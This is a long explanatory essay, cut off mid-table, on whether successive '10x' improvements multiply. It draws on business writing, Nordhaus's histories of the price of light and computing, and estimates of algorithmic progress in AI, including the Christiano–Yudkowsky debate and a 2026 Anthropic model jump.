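# Can many "10x" improvements be multiplied into a much larger gain in AI capability?

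## What does "10x better" mean, and what does multiplying such claims assume?

Technology companies, investors and journalists often describe a new product as "10x better" than the one it replaces. The "10x" is a multiplier, the ratio of a quantity after a change to the same quantity before it. A factor of ten is also called an order of magnitude.

Suppose a company releases three products in a row, each 10x better than its predecessor. In the chain argument, we multiply these gains (10 × 10 × 10) and conclude that the third product is 1,000x better than whatever people used before the first. More generally, if each of k successive products is 10x better than the one before, we conclude that the last is 10^k times better than the product that preceded the first.

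Forecasters care about the chain argument because it turns a few ordinary-sounding observations into an enormous prediction. If AI models became 10x better every year, they would be a thousand times better in three years and a million times better in six. The result depends heavily on the size of each step. Over the same three years, 5x a year would give 125x, and 2x a year only 8x. A forecaster therefore needs to know what the "10x" measures and whether the figure is accurate.

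### What the ten counts

The same phrase can refer to at least seven different quantities.

| What "10x" refers to | An example of a tenfold change |
|---|---|
| An input | A laboratory trains its next model with ten times as much computation |
| Price | A task that cost $1 now costs 10 cents |
| Speed | A ten-hour flight takes one hour |
| Amount of output | A newsletter publishes ten essays a week instead of one |
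| Error rate | A transcription program gets one word in 200 wrong instead of one in 20 |
| Score on a benchmark (a standard test) | A model answers 90% of the questions correctly instead of 9% |
| Value to the user | A customer would pay $200 a month for a service instead of $20 |

A tenfold change in one row need not produce a tenfold change in any other. A laboratory that uses ten times the training computation may get a model that is a little better or a great deal better. Even a single test result can yield different multipliers, and a company can choose which one to advertise. When a model moves from 9% to 90%, its score rises tenfold and its share of wrong answers falls about ninefold, from 91% to 10%. If the next model reaches 99%, the share of wrong answers falls tenfold again, but the score rises by only a tenth. The score could not rise tenfold again because the maximum is 100%.

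In a short essay for Quarter Mile, one writer took "10x better" literally and worked out some tenfold changes: a marathon in 12 minutes, a flight from Los Angeles to Tokyo in an hour, an average American salary of about $600,000. These are easy to picture because they are measured in minutes and dollars. The list ends with a joke that its own items would be "10x better", which is impossible to picture because their quality has no such unit. The writer fairly demands that anyone who claims 10x walk the reader through the numbers.

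Investors often make "10x" claims. George and Rodriguez (2025), in *AI Will Supercharge Modelbusters*, wrote that AI was already delivering "10x product experiences for a 1/10th of the cost". Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, so their statement is not evidence of how good the products are. Cost can be measured in dollars, but "product experiences" have no unit. They also report that customers of Decagon, an AI company, cut their costs by about 60% while doubling their satisfaction scores. The cost figure is a ratio of dollars, but a customer whose rating rises from 2 to 4 on a five-point questionnaire is not necessarily twice as satisfied.

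Gains of different kinds can sometimes be multiplied. If a machine works ten times as fast at the same hourly price, and that price then falls tenfold, a dollar buys 100 times as much work. The multiplication is valid because work per dollar is a well-defined quantity. "Experience per dollar" would not be one until someone defined a unit of experience.

### Where the tenfold threshold comes from

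Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, popularized the term "10X" in business writing with his 1996 book *Only the Paranoid Survive*. In the chapter *A "10X" Change*, he uses it for a change in which one of the competitive forces acting on a company grows to about ten times what it was recently. Five of these forces come from the Harvard professor Michael Porter (existing rivals, possible new rivals, suppliers, customers and substitute products), and Grove adds a sixth, the makers of complementary goods, as petrol complements cars. He compares a "10X" change to the difference between wind and a typhoon. A company that meets such a force reaches what he calls a strategic inflection point, where it must change its strategy or decline.

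Grove's 10X therefore describes a company's surroundings rather than a product, and he gives no unit for measuring a supplier's power before and after. His readers also disagree about the baseline. A journal review, also titled *Only the Paranoid Survive*, takes a 10X factor to be ten times a routine change in doing business, which is a different comparison. Weber (1996), in *How ‘Paranoia’ Has Helped Intel Rise to the Top*, pointed out to Grove that the internet was not an inflection point for Intel under the book's test, and that Grove had overruled the result. Grove replied that one should go through the test, "but it's not a formula". Two years later, Grove (1998), in *Keynote Transcript*, told a meeting of management scholars that he had never found a satisfactory way to tell an inflection point from an ordinary change.

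Grove also used "10x" in a way closer to its modern meaning. According to Commoncog's summary of *Only the Paranoid Survive*, he regretted having dismissed the early Macintosh and advised managers to imagine a crude first version as 10x faster and 10x better designed before judging it. This is good advice for managers who underrate new things, but the tenfold improvement is imagined.

Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, applied the number to the product itself. His rule of thumb, which Quotewise reproduces, is that a company's own technology gives it the advantage of a monopolist only if it beats the "closest substitute" at least tenfold "in some important dimension". He argues that buyers will probably see anything less as a marginal improvement, and that it will be hard to sell in a crowded market. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) explains that a company whose product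 is only twice as good is still competing, and Thiel wants founders to escape competition altogether. The review gives the example of search engines, where people remember Google but not whether Lycos was slightly better than AltaVista.

Two parts of Thiel's wording affect whether 10x claims can be multiplied. "Some important dimension" lets the founder choose the measure, and "closest substitute" sets the baseline at whatever rivals sell at the time. A company could satisfy the rule three times, first on speed, then on price, then on the range of goods in its shop, without anything about the company improving a thousandfold.

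In *Eager Sellers and Stony Buyers*, Gourville (2006) suggests that buyers demand so much because they judge a new product against the one they already have, and feel what they would give up more strongly than what they would gain. In one experiment he cites, Richard Thaler and his colleagues gave some participants coffee mugs and asked what price they would accept for them. The average was $7.12. Participants without a mug, who had to choose between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. Across such experiments, people demanded two to four times as much to part with a good as they would pay to get it, and Gourville settles on a factor of about three.

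He then applies the same bias to the seller. Developers have lived with their invention for months or years, so it has become their point of reference, and they overvalue its benefits by a factor of three too. Multiplying the two factors gives his "9x" mismatch between what innovators think buyers want and what buyers want. A buyer who triples the weight of losses will switch only if the true gains are more than three times the true losses. A developer who triples the weight of gains will see a product at that threshold as having gains nine times its losses. So a product whose gains look five times as large as its losses to its developer will look like a bad deal to buyers.

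This is a plausible account of why good products fail, but the factor of nine is less certain than it looks. The experiments concerned mugs, lottery tickets and wine, and Gourville argues that the result extends to developers but did not measure how they value their products. If each of the two factors could be anywhere from two to four, multiplying them could give anything from four to sixteen.

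Gourville recommends that companies "strive for 10x improvement" when they cannot avoid asking customers to change their habits. He credits Grove with the claim that an innovation must offer benefits ten times greater than the alternatives to transform an industry quickly, but Grove's number described a force acting on a company rather than a benefit to its customers. Gourville's examples are magnetic resonance imaging over X-rays, angioplasty over bypass surgery, and psychiatric drugs over frontal lobotomy. He does not say what is ten times greater, and it is hard to think of one quantity that would cover all three cases.

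These rules concern the point at which people switch products, and switching is a poor measure of improvement. Gourville compares the DVD player with the TiVo video recorder, both of which reached the market in the late 1990s. By the end of 2005, Americans had bought more than 80 million DVD players and only 4 million TiVos. He considers the TiVo the greater advance over the videocassette recorder because it could pause live television, but the DVD player sold better because its owners had to do almost nothing new to use it. Even if a tenfold threshold for switching were correct, a forecaster could not use it to determine how much better any product was.

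### When the measure itself changes

Disruptive technologies, which Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School named, cause deeper trouble for the chain argument. He studied the history of computer disk drives, first in *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), to learn why leading manufacturers so often lost their lead when the market changed. Many of the changes that undid them came from disruptive technologies. As Danneels summarises the theory, a disruptive product at first falls short on the measure that mainstream customers value most, and it sells to a niche that values something else, on which it excels. With further development it becomes good enough for the mainstream as well. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald complain that people use the word more broadly, for any upheaval in which a successful company stumbles.

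Typical disk drives from 1981 illustrate the definition. The 8-inch drive was standard in minicomputers, which were about the size of a desk or cabinet, and the 5.25-inch drive had been on sale for less than a year.

| Attribute | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Access time | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
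| Physical volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |
| Cost of the whole drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |

No single number describes how much better or worse the new disk drive was than the old one, because buyers valued different things. Minicomputer makers considered it much worse because it held a sixth as much data, took five times as long to find data and cost four times as much per megabyte. Makers of desktop computers cared more that it was $1,000 cheaper and a fraction of the size and weight.

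The same thing happened several other times when drives shrank. The first 8-inch drives held 10 to 40 megabytes, but mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400, so the drives' manufacturers sold them for use in minicomputers, where the old 14-inch drives were too big and too expensive. The 3.5-inch drive was later adopted in portable machines because it was light and rugged and used little power. The first large market for the 1.8-inch drive was in portable heart monitors.

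Suppose someone had called each of these drives "10x better" in its new market. The claims could all have been fair, but multiplying them would have produced a meaningless number, because minicomputer, desktop and laptop makers each judged drives by a different standard. In some cases the multiplier for the new buyers is undefined, because the old drive did not fit in their machine and was worth nothing to them, so calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

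Multiplication works along a single row of the table. Each generation of drives was physically smaller than the last, so the reductions in volume can be multiplied together. Gains in capacity can be multiplied too. The capacity of new 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50% a year in the 1980s, which compounds to roughly 58-fold over ten years. But the capacity that makers put into a typical desktop computer grew by about 25% a year, or roughly ninefold over ten years. Both figures are valid measures of growth in megabytes, but a forecaster who wanted to know how much more storage ordinary users would have should have used the second.

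Grove accepted Christensen's thesis, telling an audience in 1998 that it did not matter how inferior a new approach was as long as it was good enough for the market. His example was the small steel mills that started with low-quality reinforcing bars and worked their way up to steel plate. A newcomer can evidently overturn an industry without a tenfold advantage.

### What the chain argument needs

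Call the quantity of interest q, with q₀ for its value at the start and q₁, q₂ and q₃ for its values after each product. Then

q₃/q₀ = (q₁/q₀) × (q₂/q₁) × (q₃/q₂).

The middle terms cancel, so if each ratio on the right is ten, the whole gain is 1,000. This identity is the chain argument's only justification, and it holds only when q₁ is the same quantity at the end of the first step as at the start of the second, and likewise for q₂ between the second and third steps.

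So every step must refer to the same quantity, a requirement that the disk-drive buyers' idea of "better" did not meet. That quantity must also be on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as time and money do, so "twice as much" is meaningful. Temperature in degrees Celsius is not on a ratio scale (20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10), and many test scores may not be either.

The tasks also have to stay fixed. Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours drafting contracts and ten hours searching case law. One product makes the drafting 10x faster, and its successor drafts at the same speed but makes the searching 10x faster. Multiplying the two claims gives 100x, but the lawyer's 20 hours have become two, a gain of 10x. Each claim was true for its own task. A fair comparison needs one task basket, a fixed set of tasks with weights, for the whole chain.

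Gains can also overlap, which is easy to miss. For example, a spam filter that stops 90 of every 100 junk messages cuts junk tenfold, and a second filter might do the same when tested on unfiltered mail. Running one after the other cuts junk a hundredfold only if the second catches nine of the ten messages that the first lets through. If it catches only the same 90, ten still arrive and the second filter adds nothing. Multiplying the gains therefore requires testing the second filter on the mail that the first lets through. A bottleneck, meaning a slow part of the job that none of the improvements speeds up, can also keep the total gain far below the product of the separate gains.

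Finally, the estimates have to be unbiased, because any exaggeration is multiplied too. Gourville's factor of three for developers illustrates this, though nobody has shown that it applies to AI companies. If a maker reports 10x whenever the true gain is about 3.3x, three products have a combined claimed gain of 1,000x and a real gain of about 37x. With six products, the claimed gain is 1,000,000x and the real gain is roughly 1,400x.

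## When have successive improvements multiplied into a very large gain?

The best evidence for the chain argument comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who tracked the prices of artificial light and arithmetic across successive technologies. Each new lamp or calculating machine provided more of the same service, so he could measure every step in the same unit.

### Light

A lumen is a unit of light output. A traditional 60-watt bulb gives off 860 lumens, and one lumen for an hour is a lumen-hour. Nordhaus wanted to know what a lumen-hour had cost at different times in history, and he measured the oldest light sources himself. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 20 pounds of wood in an open fire for three hours and recorded the fire's light with a Minolta light meter. He then did the same with a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil.

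Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives the amount of light that each later source produced per watt of power.

| Light source | Lumens per watt | Multiplier over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.060 | |
| Candle of spermaceti (a whale wax) | 0.101 | 1.7 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.135 | 1.3 |
| Early town-gas lamp | 0.246 | 1.8 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
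| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 | 4.8 |

The last bulb gives about 1,140 times as much light per watt as the first lamp, and multiplying the six figures in the right-hand column gives the same number. Only one step, from gas to electricity, was tenfold. The three steps before it together gave about a fourfold gain. Engineers later took a century to improve the filament bulb more than fivefold.

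The total gain is larger if we start with the open fire. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, report Nordhaus's finding that a compact fluorescent lamp gets 30,000 times as much light from the same energy as a cave dweller's fire did. AIER, an American economic research institute, quotes Nordhaus's estimate that the Paleolithic oil lamp was perhaps ten times as efficient as the open fire, an improvement of 0.0004% a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes more than half a million years, whereas efficiency rose by a factor of 900 between 1800 and 1992. Multiplying the steps gives the size of the total gain, but a forecaster also needs to know how long each step will take.

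How much work it takes to get light depends only partly on efficiency. Human Progress cites Nordhaus's estimate that our Paleolithic ancestors worked 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, for 1,000 lumen-hours. Suppose electricity now costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a worker earns $20 an hour. Ignoring the price of the bulb, a compact fluorescent then produces 1,000 lumen-hours for about a fifth of a cent, or less than half a second's pay. That is roughly a 500,000-fold gain. A factor of about 30,000 comes from getting more light out of each unit of energy, and the remaining factor of about 17 comes from getting more energy for each hour of work. We can multiply these two different kinds of gain because their units cancel.

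### Why official price indexes missed most of the gain

Government price statistics mostly do not show this fall in the price of light. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, Nordhaus (1994) compared his price of light with a traditional price index for lighting and found that the index overstated the growth in price by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century.

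Bresnahan and Gordon describe the procedure that causes this kind of error in the US Consumer Price Index. When a new item replaces an old one, statisticians price both in the same month and treat the whole price difference as a difference in quality. Suppose gas lighting costs a household $10 a month and electric lighting of the same brightness costs $2. The household now pays a fifth as much for its light, but the index does not fall, because the statisticians assume the $2 service is worth a fifth as much as the $10 one. From then on, the index follows the price of electric light.

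New products also enter the index late, often after their steepest fall in price. The US index did not include cars until 1935, or videocassette recorders until 1987, about a decade after they began to sell in volume. An official index therefore multiplies the gains within each technology but leaves out many of the gains from switching to a new one. In the table above, it could miss the whole tenfold gain from gas to electricity.

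Pricing the lumen avoids this problem because a lumen from a whale-oil lamp is the same as a lumen from a bulb. But Nordhaus also used the error he had found in lighting to guess at the error in prices generally. Official figures show American real wages rising 13-fold from 1800 to 1992. His corrected estimates were 40-fold on cautious assumptions and 190-fold on bolder ones.

The economist Charles Hulten tested these numbers by working backwards from average disposable income in 1991, about $17,200. The official figure implies an average income in 1800 of $1,300 in 1991 dollars, and the other two imply $430 and $90. Bresnahan and Gordon find these results hard to believe. They suggest that each additional lumen benefits people less, and that someone living in 1800 would have valued modern goods differently from someone who grew up with them. They also point out that our great-grandparents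 would think we waste light, because it is now so cheap that we use it for things that hardly matter. The multiplication is sound for light, but having 1,000 times as much light does not make people 1,000 times better off.

### Computing

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, did the same for arithmetic. He compared 253 devices with a person calculating by hand. His unit of computing power is roughly the speed of someone who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds.

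Calculating machines improved slowly for a long time. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk could add columns of figures six times as fast with one of its adding machines as by hand. In a 1946 competition in Tokyo, a champion abacus user beat the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan in four of five contests. Before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

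From 1850 to 2006, computing speed rose about 2 trillion-fold, and the number of computations a dollar buys, after inflation, rose about 7 trillion-fold. The number an hour's wages buy rose about 73 trillion-fold, because wages grew roughly ten times as much as prices. Nearly all of this happened after 1945. Compounding the annual rates Nordhaus estimated for each decade gives the following gains.

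| Period | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic rate) | Approximate gain in computations per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 90-fold |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 70-fold |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 38-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 800-fold |

These six gains multiply to nearly 3 trillion. The gains continued as engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to microprocessors, but their sizes varied widely. Someone in 1985 who expected the next decade to repeat the last would have predicted a ninefold gain, which was too low by a factor of nearly 200.

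Progress in computing is harder to measure than progress in lighting because people kept changing what they used the machines for. The earliest calculators only added, but by 2000 the standard tests of a computer included chess, word processing, face recognition and a simulation of quantum physics. Nordhaus could not run those programs on an adding machine, so he linked several measures: speed of addition for the early machines, then formulas that also included multiplication and memory, then modern benchmarks. Each link replaced one set of tasks with another, and small errors at the links could have compounded into a large one.

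He therefore compared the two ends of the chain directly. A colleague had a Dell personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. From the times, Nordhaus calculated that it was 470 billion times as powerful as a person working by hand. His chained index gave 410 billion. The two figures differ by only about 15%, which is strong evidence that errors did not build up much along the chain. But the test covers only addition and multiplication. For tasks that no early machine could do, Nordhaus thinks the true gain is, if anything, larger than his index shows.

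He also found that the measured rate of improvement can depend heavily on the benchmark. When he compared two tests on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months, performance per dollar improved by 38% a year on one and 24% on the other, and the organisations that ran the tests could not explain why. If that gap lasted for ten years, the total gains measured by the two benchmarks would differ by a factor of four.

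Official statistics also understated progress here, at least as a measure of computation. From 1969 to 2004, the US government's price index for computers fell by roughly 20% a year after inflation, while Nordhaus's price of computing power fell by about 50% a year. Over 35 years, this difference compounds to more than ten-thousandfold. The official index relied on the prices of a computer's components and did not measure performance.

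Part of the difference is real, because people who buy a computer pay for more than computation. In late 2005 an Intel processor cost $218, but the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The rest went on disk drives, ports, software, assembly and the box, whose prices fell more slowly. Nordhaus's figure is the better measure of how much cheaper computation became, but it overstates how much cheaper computers became.

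### Effective compute in AI

AI researchers use a similar method to measure progress in training. Training a language model, a program that learns to predict text, takes a very large number of calculations on specialised chips. Over time, researchers find ways to get the same result with fewer calculations. Effective compute is the amount of computation an older method would have needed for the same result, so it reflects both increases in computation and improvements in method.

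Suppose a laboratory uses ten times as many calculations as last year, and its new method needs a third as many calculations as the old one to reach a given score. Its effective compute has risen 30-fold. The two gains multiply because both are ratios of the number of calculations.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls each improvement in method a "compute multiplier". A multiplier of 2 could halve the cost of reaching a given score on a coding test, for example from $10 million to $5 million. He says that the leading companies often find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes find medium ones of about 2, and very occasionally find large ones of about 10. In 2025, he guessed that the combined gain was about 4x a year. One medium multiplier and four small ones would produce a gain of that size (2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 4.1).

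The nanoGPT speedrun is a clear small-scale example of successive improvements multiplying. Programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on fixed hardware. Each new record builds on earlier ones, so a change counts only if it helps on top of the changes already there. This means overlapping gains aren't counted twice, and the speedups multiply exactly. Individual gains can be small and come from routine changes. In 2024, installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the program uses, made training 9% faster. Thirty gains of that size in a row would make training about 13 times as fast.

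In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) discusses a larger example. He compares the cost of training GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI made in 2019, with that of nanochat, a recent model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy that performs equally well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy puts the cost of GPT-2 at about $43,000 (32 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each) and that of nanochat at $73, so training became about 600 times cheaper in seven years.

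Byrnes suggests how the gain might break down:

| Source of the gain | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Fitting the program to its hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training text | 8 |
| All together | 600 |

The 600-fold total is fairly solid because it is a ratio of two prices for the same result. Byrnes guessed at the breakdown, choosing four plausible numbers that multiply to 600, and says he did not check them in detail. If better training text contributed less than he supposes, something else must have contributed more.

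The largest factor may also depend on the test. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, whereas Karpathy used carefully selected educational material. Such material is good preparation for tests of reasoning and knowledge, but it might help much less with other tasks.

### Do the separate gains add up?

Three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress in AI appear to agree closely. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Amodei's estimate of 4x a year implies a halving every six months. *Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, estimated gains of about 3x a year, which implies a halving around every seven and a half months.

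Byrnes argues that the agreement is a coincidence. The first two estimates concern the cost of training a model, while the third concerns the cost of running one. He accepts the third but thinks most of it comes from distillation, in which a company uses a large model to train a small one, so the small models improve whenever the largest ones do. He disputes both training estimates, for different reasons.

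His argument against Epoch's estimate relies on a second 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which tried to account for the total one change at a time. It used ablation experiments, in which researchers train a model with and without a particular improvement to see how much computation it saves. Byrnes reports that "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, roughly halved the computation needed, and that five other changes, including how a model splits text into pieces and the schedule on which it learns, together gave less than 1.5x. The combined gain is about 3x.

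At Epoch's rate, the computation needed would have fallen about 300-fold between the start of 2018 and the middle of 2023, when the study ends. Dividing out a factor of three leaves a reduction of about 100-fold to explain.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. One was the switch around 2018 from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the basis of today's language models. The other came in 2022, when researchers corrected a mistake about how to divide computation between making a model larger and training it on more text.

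Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the LSTM needs ten times as much computation as the Transformer for a small training run, and 100 times as much for a run 1,000 times as large. If a laboratory adopts the Transformer and then scales up 1,000-fold, its effective compute rises by a further factor of 10,000. More hardware accounts for a factor of 1,000. The remaining factor of ten looks like algorithmic progress, but nobody improved the algorithm during the scale-up.

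Byrnes calls this an artefact of Epoch's method. That seems slightly too harsh, because the laboratory would have needed 10,000 times as much computation to keep up using an LSTM, and effective compute is supposed to measure exactly that. But the estimate is dangerous to extrapolate, because the extra tenfold gain would stop if the laboratory stopped buying hardware. A forecaster therefore cannot treat hardware growth and algorithmic improvement as independent trends and multiply them.

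Amodei's figure of 4x a year is also much higher than the 1.68x a year that his team estimated in a 2020 paper. Over seven years, 4x a year would compound to about 16,000x, but 1.68x a year to only about 38x. Some readers replied to Byrnes that Amodei may have meant 4x as a recent rate, with slower progress before. Byrnes thinks Amodei's description still implies at least 3,000x in total, which he finds hard to believe.

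Byrnes suspects that some gains have been counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of the theoretical speed of its chips. It buys more chips, which are harder to coordinate, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then raise it back to 60%, making the larger system 1.5 times as fast. Amodei might record this as a 1.5x compute multiplier, but a forecaster who also counts the full speed of the new chips has already included that gain. Byrnes adds that such gains have a ceiling, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's theoretical speed.

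Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have contributed less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the Transformer itself and the 2022 correction. He gets this by multiplying 3x for mixture of experts, 1.5x for the five smaller changes and 2x for improvements the study left out.

This estimate is also uncertain. Byrnes writes that he has no experience of training language models and that Amodei knows more about it than almost anyone. He raised his figure from between 3x and 5x to 10x after readers commented on his first version. The figure also leaves out several kinds of progress, including methods that let a model handle much longer documents, which are probably very important but which he could not find a way to quantify. It also leaves out training a model to reason at length before it answers, which makes new results possible more than it reduces the compute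 needed to reach old ones. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that training efficiency improves by a steady 3x or 4x a year, but it is not an estimate of how much AI has improved overall.

### Many small steps or a few large ones?

AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about the size of the steps in a 2021 written debate on the pace of AI progress. Christiano expects large gains to build up from many small ones, while Yudkowsky thinks a few important insights could produce very large gains suddenly. Forecasters can learn a good deal from the average rate of past progress if Christiano is right, but the average may not reflect the one step that matters if Yudkowsky is right.

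Christiano argues that when a product is worth little, few researchers work on it, and they may overlook a big improvement. As the product becomes valuable, companies hire many more people, who find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling in quality takes more effort.

He guessed in 2021 that it cost around $10 million to double the quality of a language model, and he expected this to rise to $100 million within a few years and later to more than $1 billion. He thought halving costs in the semiconductor industry might take something like $100 billion. A startup might occasionally spend $100 million and get a fourfold gain, but this should become rarer as more money enters the field. He said he did not really know the current figure, so the upward trend matters more than the exact amounts.

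He therefore made a testable prediction. He said he would be very surprised if, in a few years, one clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computation.

In December 2021, shortly after the debate, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced RETRO, a model that could search a database of 2 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) while predicting text, so it did not have to store all its knowledge internally. DeepMind reported that RETRO matched GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, with 25 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and less than a tenth of the training computation. One reader asked Christiano whether a tenfold gain was larger than he would have thought possible.

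Christiano replied that his prediction was about a few years later, when the field would be more crowded. He also doubted that RETRO's gain was equivalent to ten times as much computation in practice. RETRO predicted text better because it looked up relevant information. In most real applications, developers already find that information and give it to the model, so RETRO's search would add much less. Another reader pointed out that some of the improvement seemed to come from finding near-copies of the test passages in the database. Christiano concluded that even a true tenfold gain on text prediction would matter much less for the tasks people care about.

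This reply is reasonable, but it makes his prediction harder to test. If an innovation has to be worth four times as much computation on the tasks people care about, someone has to choose those tasks and measure the gain on them. Otherwise a supporter of small steps could dismiss almost any large gain as a gain on the wrong task.

A second objection concerned tasks that models still did very badly. Researchers had estimated from the trend at the time that a language model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Even a model with 10^14 parameters would be too small by a factor of 10^21. The reader who raised this objection expected many improvements of 1,000x or more over the trend. Christiano replied that no single advance would be worth 1,000x once many people were working on AI for mathematics, though he accepted that AI might solve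 olympiad problems before then.

Models far smaller than 10^14 parameters have since scored well above 40% on MATH. By the measure in that objection, AI improved by more than 20 orders of magnitude, though nobody found 21 separate tenfold improvements. The old trend was almost flat, so a modest rise in the score would have required an enormous increase in model size. Compute multipliers have the same weakness. Where extra computation barely helps the old method, any better method will seem equivalent to an enormous increase in computation.

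Christiano did not count the Transformer as a counterexample because he thought its advantage over the LSTM was too small. But he said he would be surprised by an innovation that let an algorithm keep improving with scale when it previously could not. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the Transformer comes closer to this than he allowed, because its advantage was moderate at first and grew as companies trained larger models. It was one idea, which supports Yudkowsky, but most of its benefit arrived gradually, as Christiano expected.

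Byrnes reads the same history as evidence that researchers soon approach the limit of whatever method they are using. He still expects a sudden jump at some point, because he thinks a different method will eventually replace language models. Small gains within one method do not rule out a large gain from switching to another, just as decades of small improvements to gas lamps would not have ruled out the electric bulb.

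### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to be a large step forward. The company had been tracking its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), the scores had risen along a nearly straight line until this model.

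The size of the jump depends on when the faster trend began. If it began with Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months before Mythos Preview, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The article's title comes from the larger figure, since two months at 4.28 times the old rate equals 8.6 months of progress at that rate. When its author instead read the scores for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview off Anthropic's graph, the gap was about eight points, or roughly six months of progress at the old rate.

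Several facts favour Yudkowsky's view. Hundreds of people were trying to improve these models, yet one company still moved well ahead of its own trend in two months. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said its staff had made them without much help from AI. This suggests that researchers had not yet found all the large improvements.

We do not know, however, whether Anthropic found one large improvement or 20 small ones, because it kept the details secret. Some of the jump may have come from more computation. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of larger models, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that larger or better initial training explained a substantial part of the jump. He guessed that the amount of computation was about what the industry's long-term trend would predict, but that could still have been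 a large increase for Anthropic. The company had also chosen some of the benchmarks itself, and it may have worked harder on those than on others.

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, is better evidence for Christiano because it was back on the old trend. If Anthropic had found an insight that improved every model, we might have expected Opus 4.7 to benefit too, though the announcements may have been too close together for the company to use it.

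The jump is also smaller than it sounds compared with Christiano's factor of four. Suppose Anthropic's effective compute normally grows tenfold a year. Two months of progress were expected anyway, so only the extra four to 6.6 months were a surprise, and at that rate they are worth a factor of between two and 3.5. Any additional hardware would reduce the part that came from new ideas. A faster normal rate of growth could push the figure above four, so this calculation is not conclusive, but it shows that a striking jump on a graph can be consistent with fairly small steps.

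The article also extrapolates from a single jump. Its author estimates that Mythos Preview could succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person 87 hours. If this length then doubled every month, it would reach about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, after seven months. This calculation assumes that a pace seen once would be repeated seven more times. The author does not consider this likely and thinks the jump was probably an outlier.

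### Which conditions these cases meet

The cases differ in how well they meet the conditions for multiplying gains.

| Case | Is the quantity the same throughout, and on a ratio scale? | Are the tasks fixed? | Does each gain count only once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Yes, lumen-hours | Yes | Yes |
| Computing | Yes, computations | No, but a direct test of arithmetic found little error | Yes |
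| nanoGPT speedrun | Yes, training time | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-2 to nanochat | Yes, dollars | Yes | Yes for the total, but the breakdown is a guess |
| Effective compute over many years | Yes, but the multiplier depends on the size of the training run | Varies between estimates | Doubtful |
| Mythos Preview | No, ECI points are not on a ratio scale | Anthropic chose some of the benchmarks | Unknown |

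In all four successful cases, somebody held the result constant and measured the cost of producing it. Very large multipliers are possible on this measure because a cost can keep falling towards zero, but the measure doesn't show how valuable a better result would be. For example, Karpathy made a model like GPT-2 about 600 times cheaper to train, and the resulting model was about as good as GPT-2.

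## Can capability scores be turned into "times better"?

When a new method produces the same result for less money, we can divide the old cost by the new one. But to compare a better result with a worse one, we need a score for each, and many of the scores AI researchers use cannot sensibly be divided.

### Which numbers have ratios

In the 1940s the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales of measurement into four types. As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains, he started from the fact that we can often record the same measurement in more than one legitimate way, such as a table's length in inches or centimetres. Stevens argued that we should rely only on conclusions that hold whichever way we choose. Most of the examples below come from his list, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces.

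| Type of scale | Example | Changes that leave the scale equally good | What we can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on players' shirts | Any swap of labels | Whether two things are the same |
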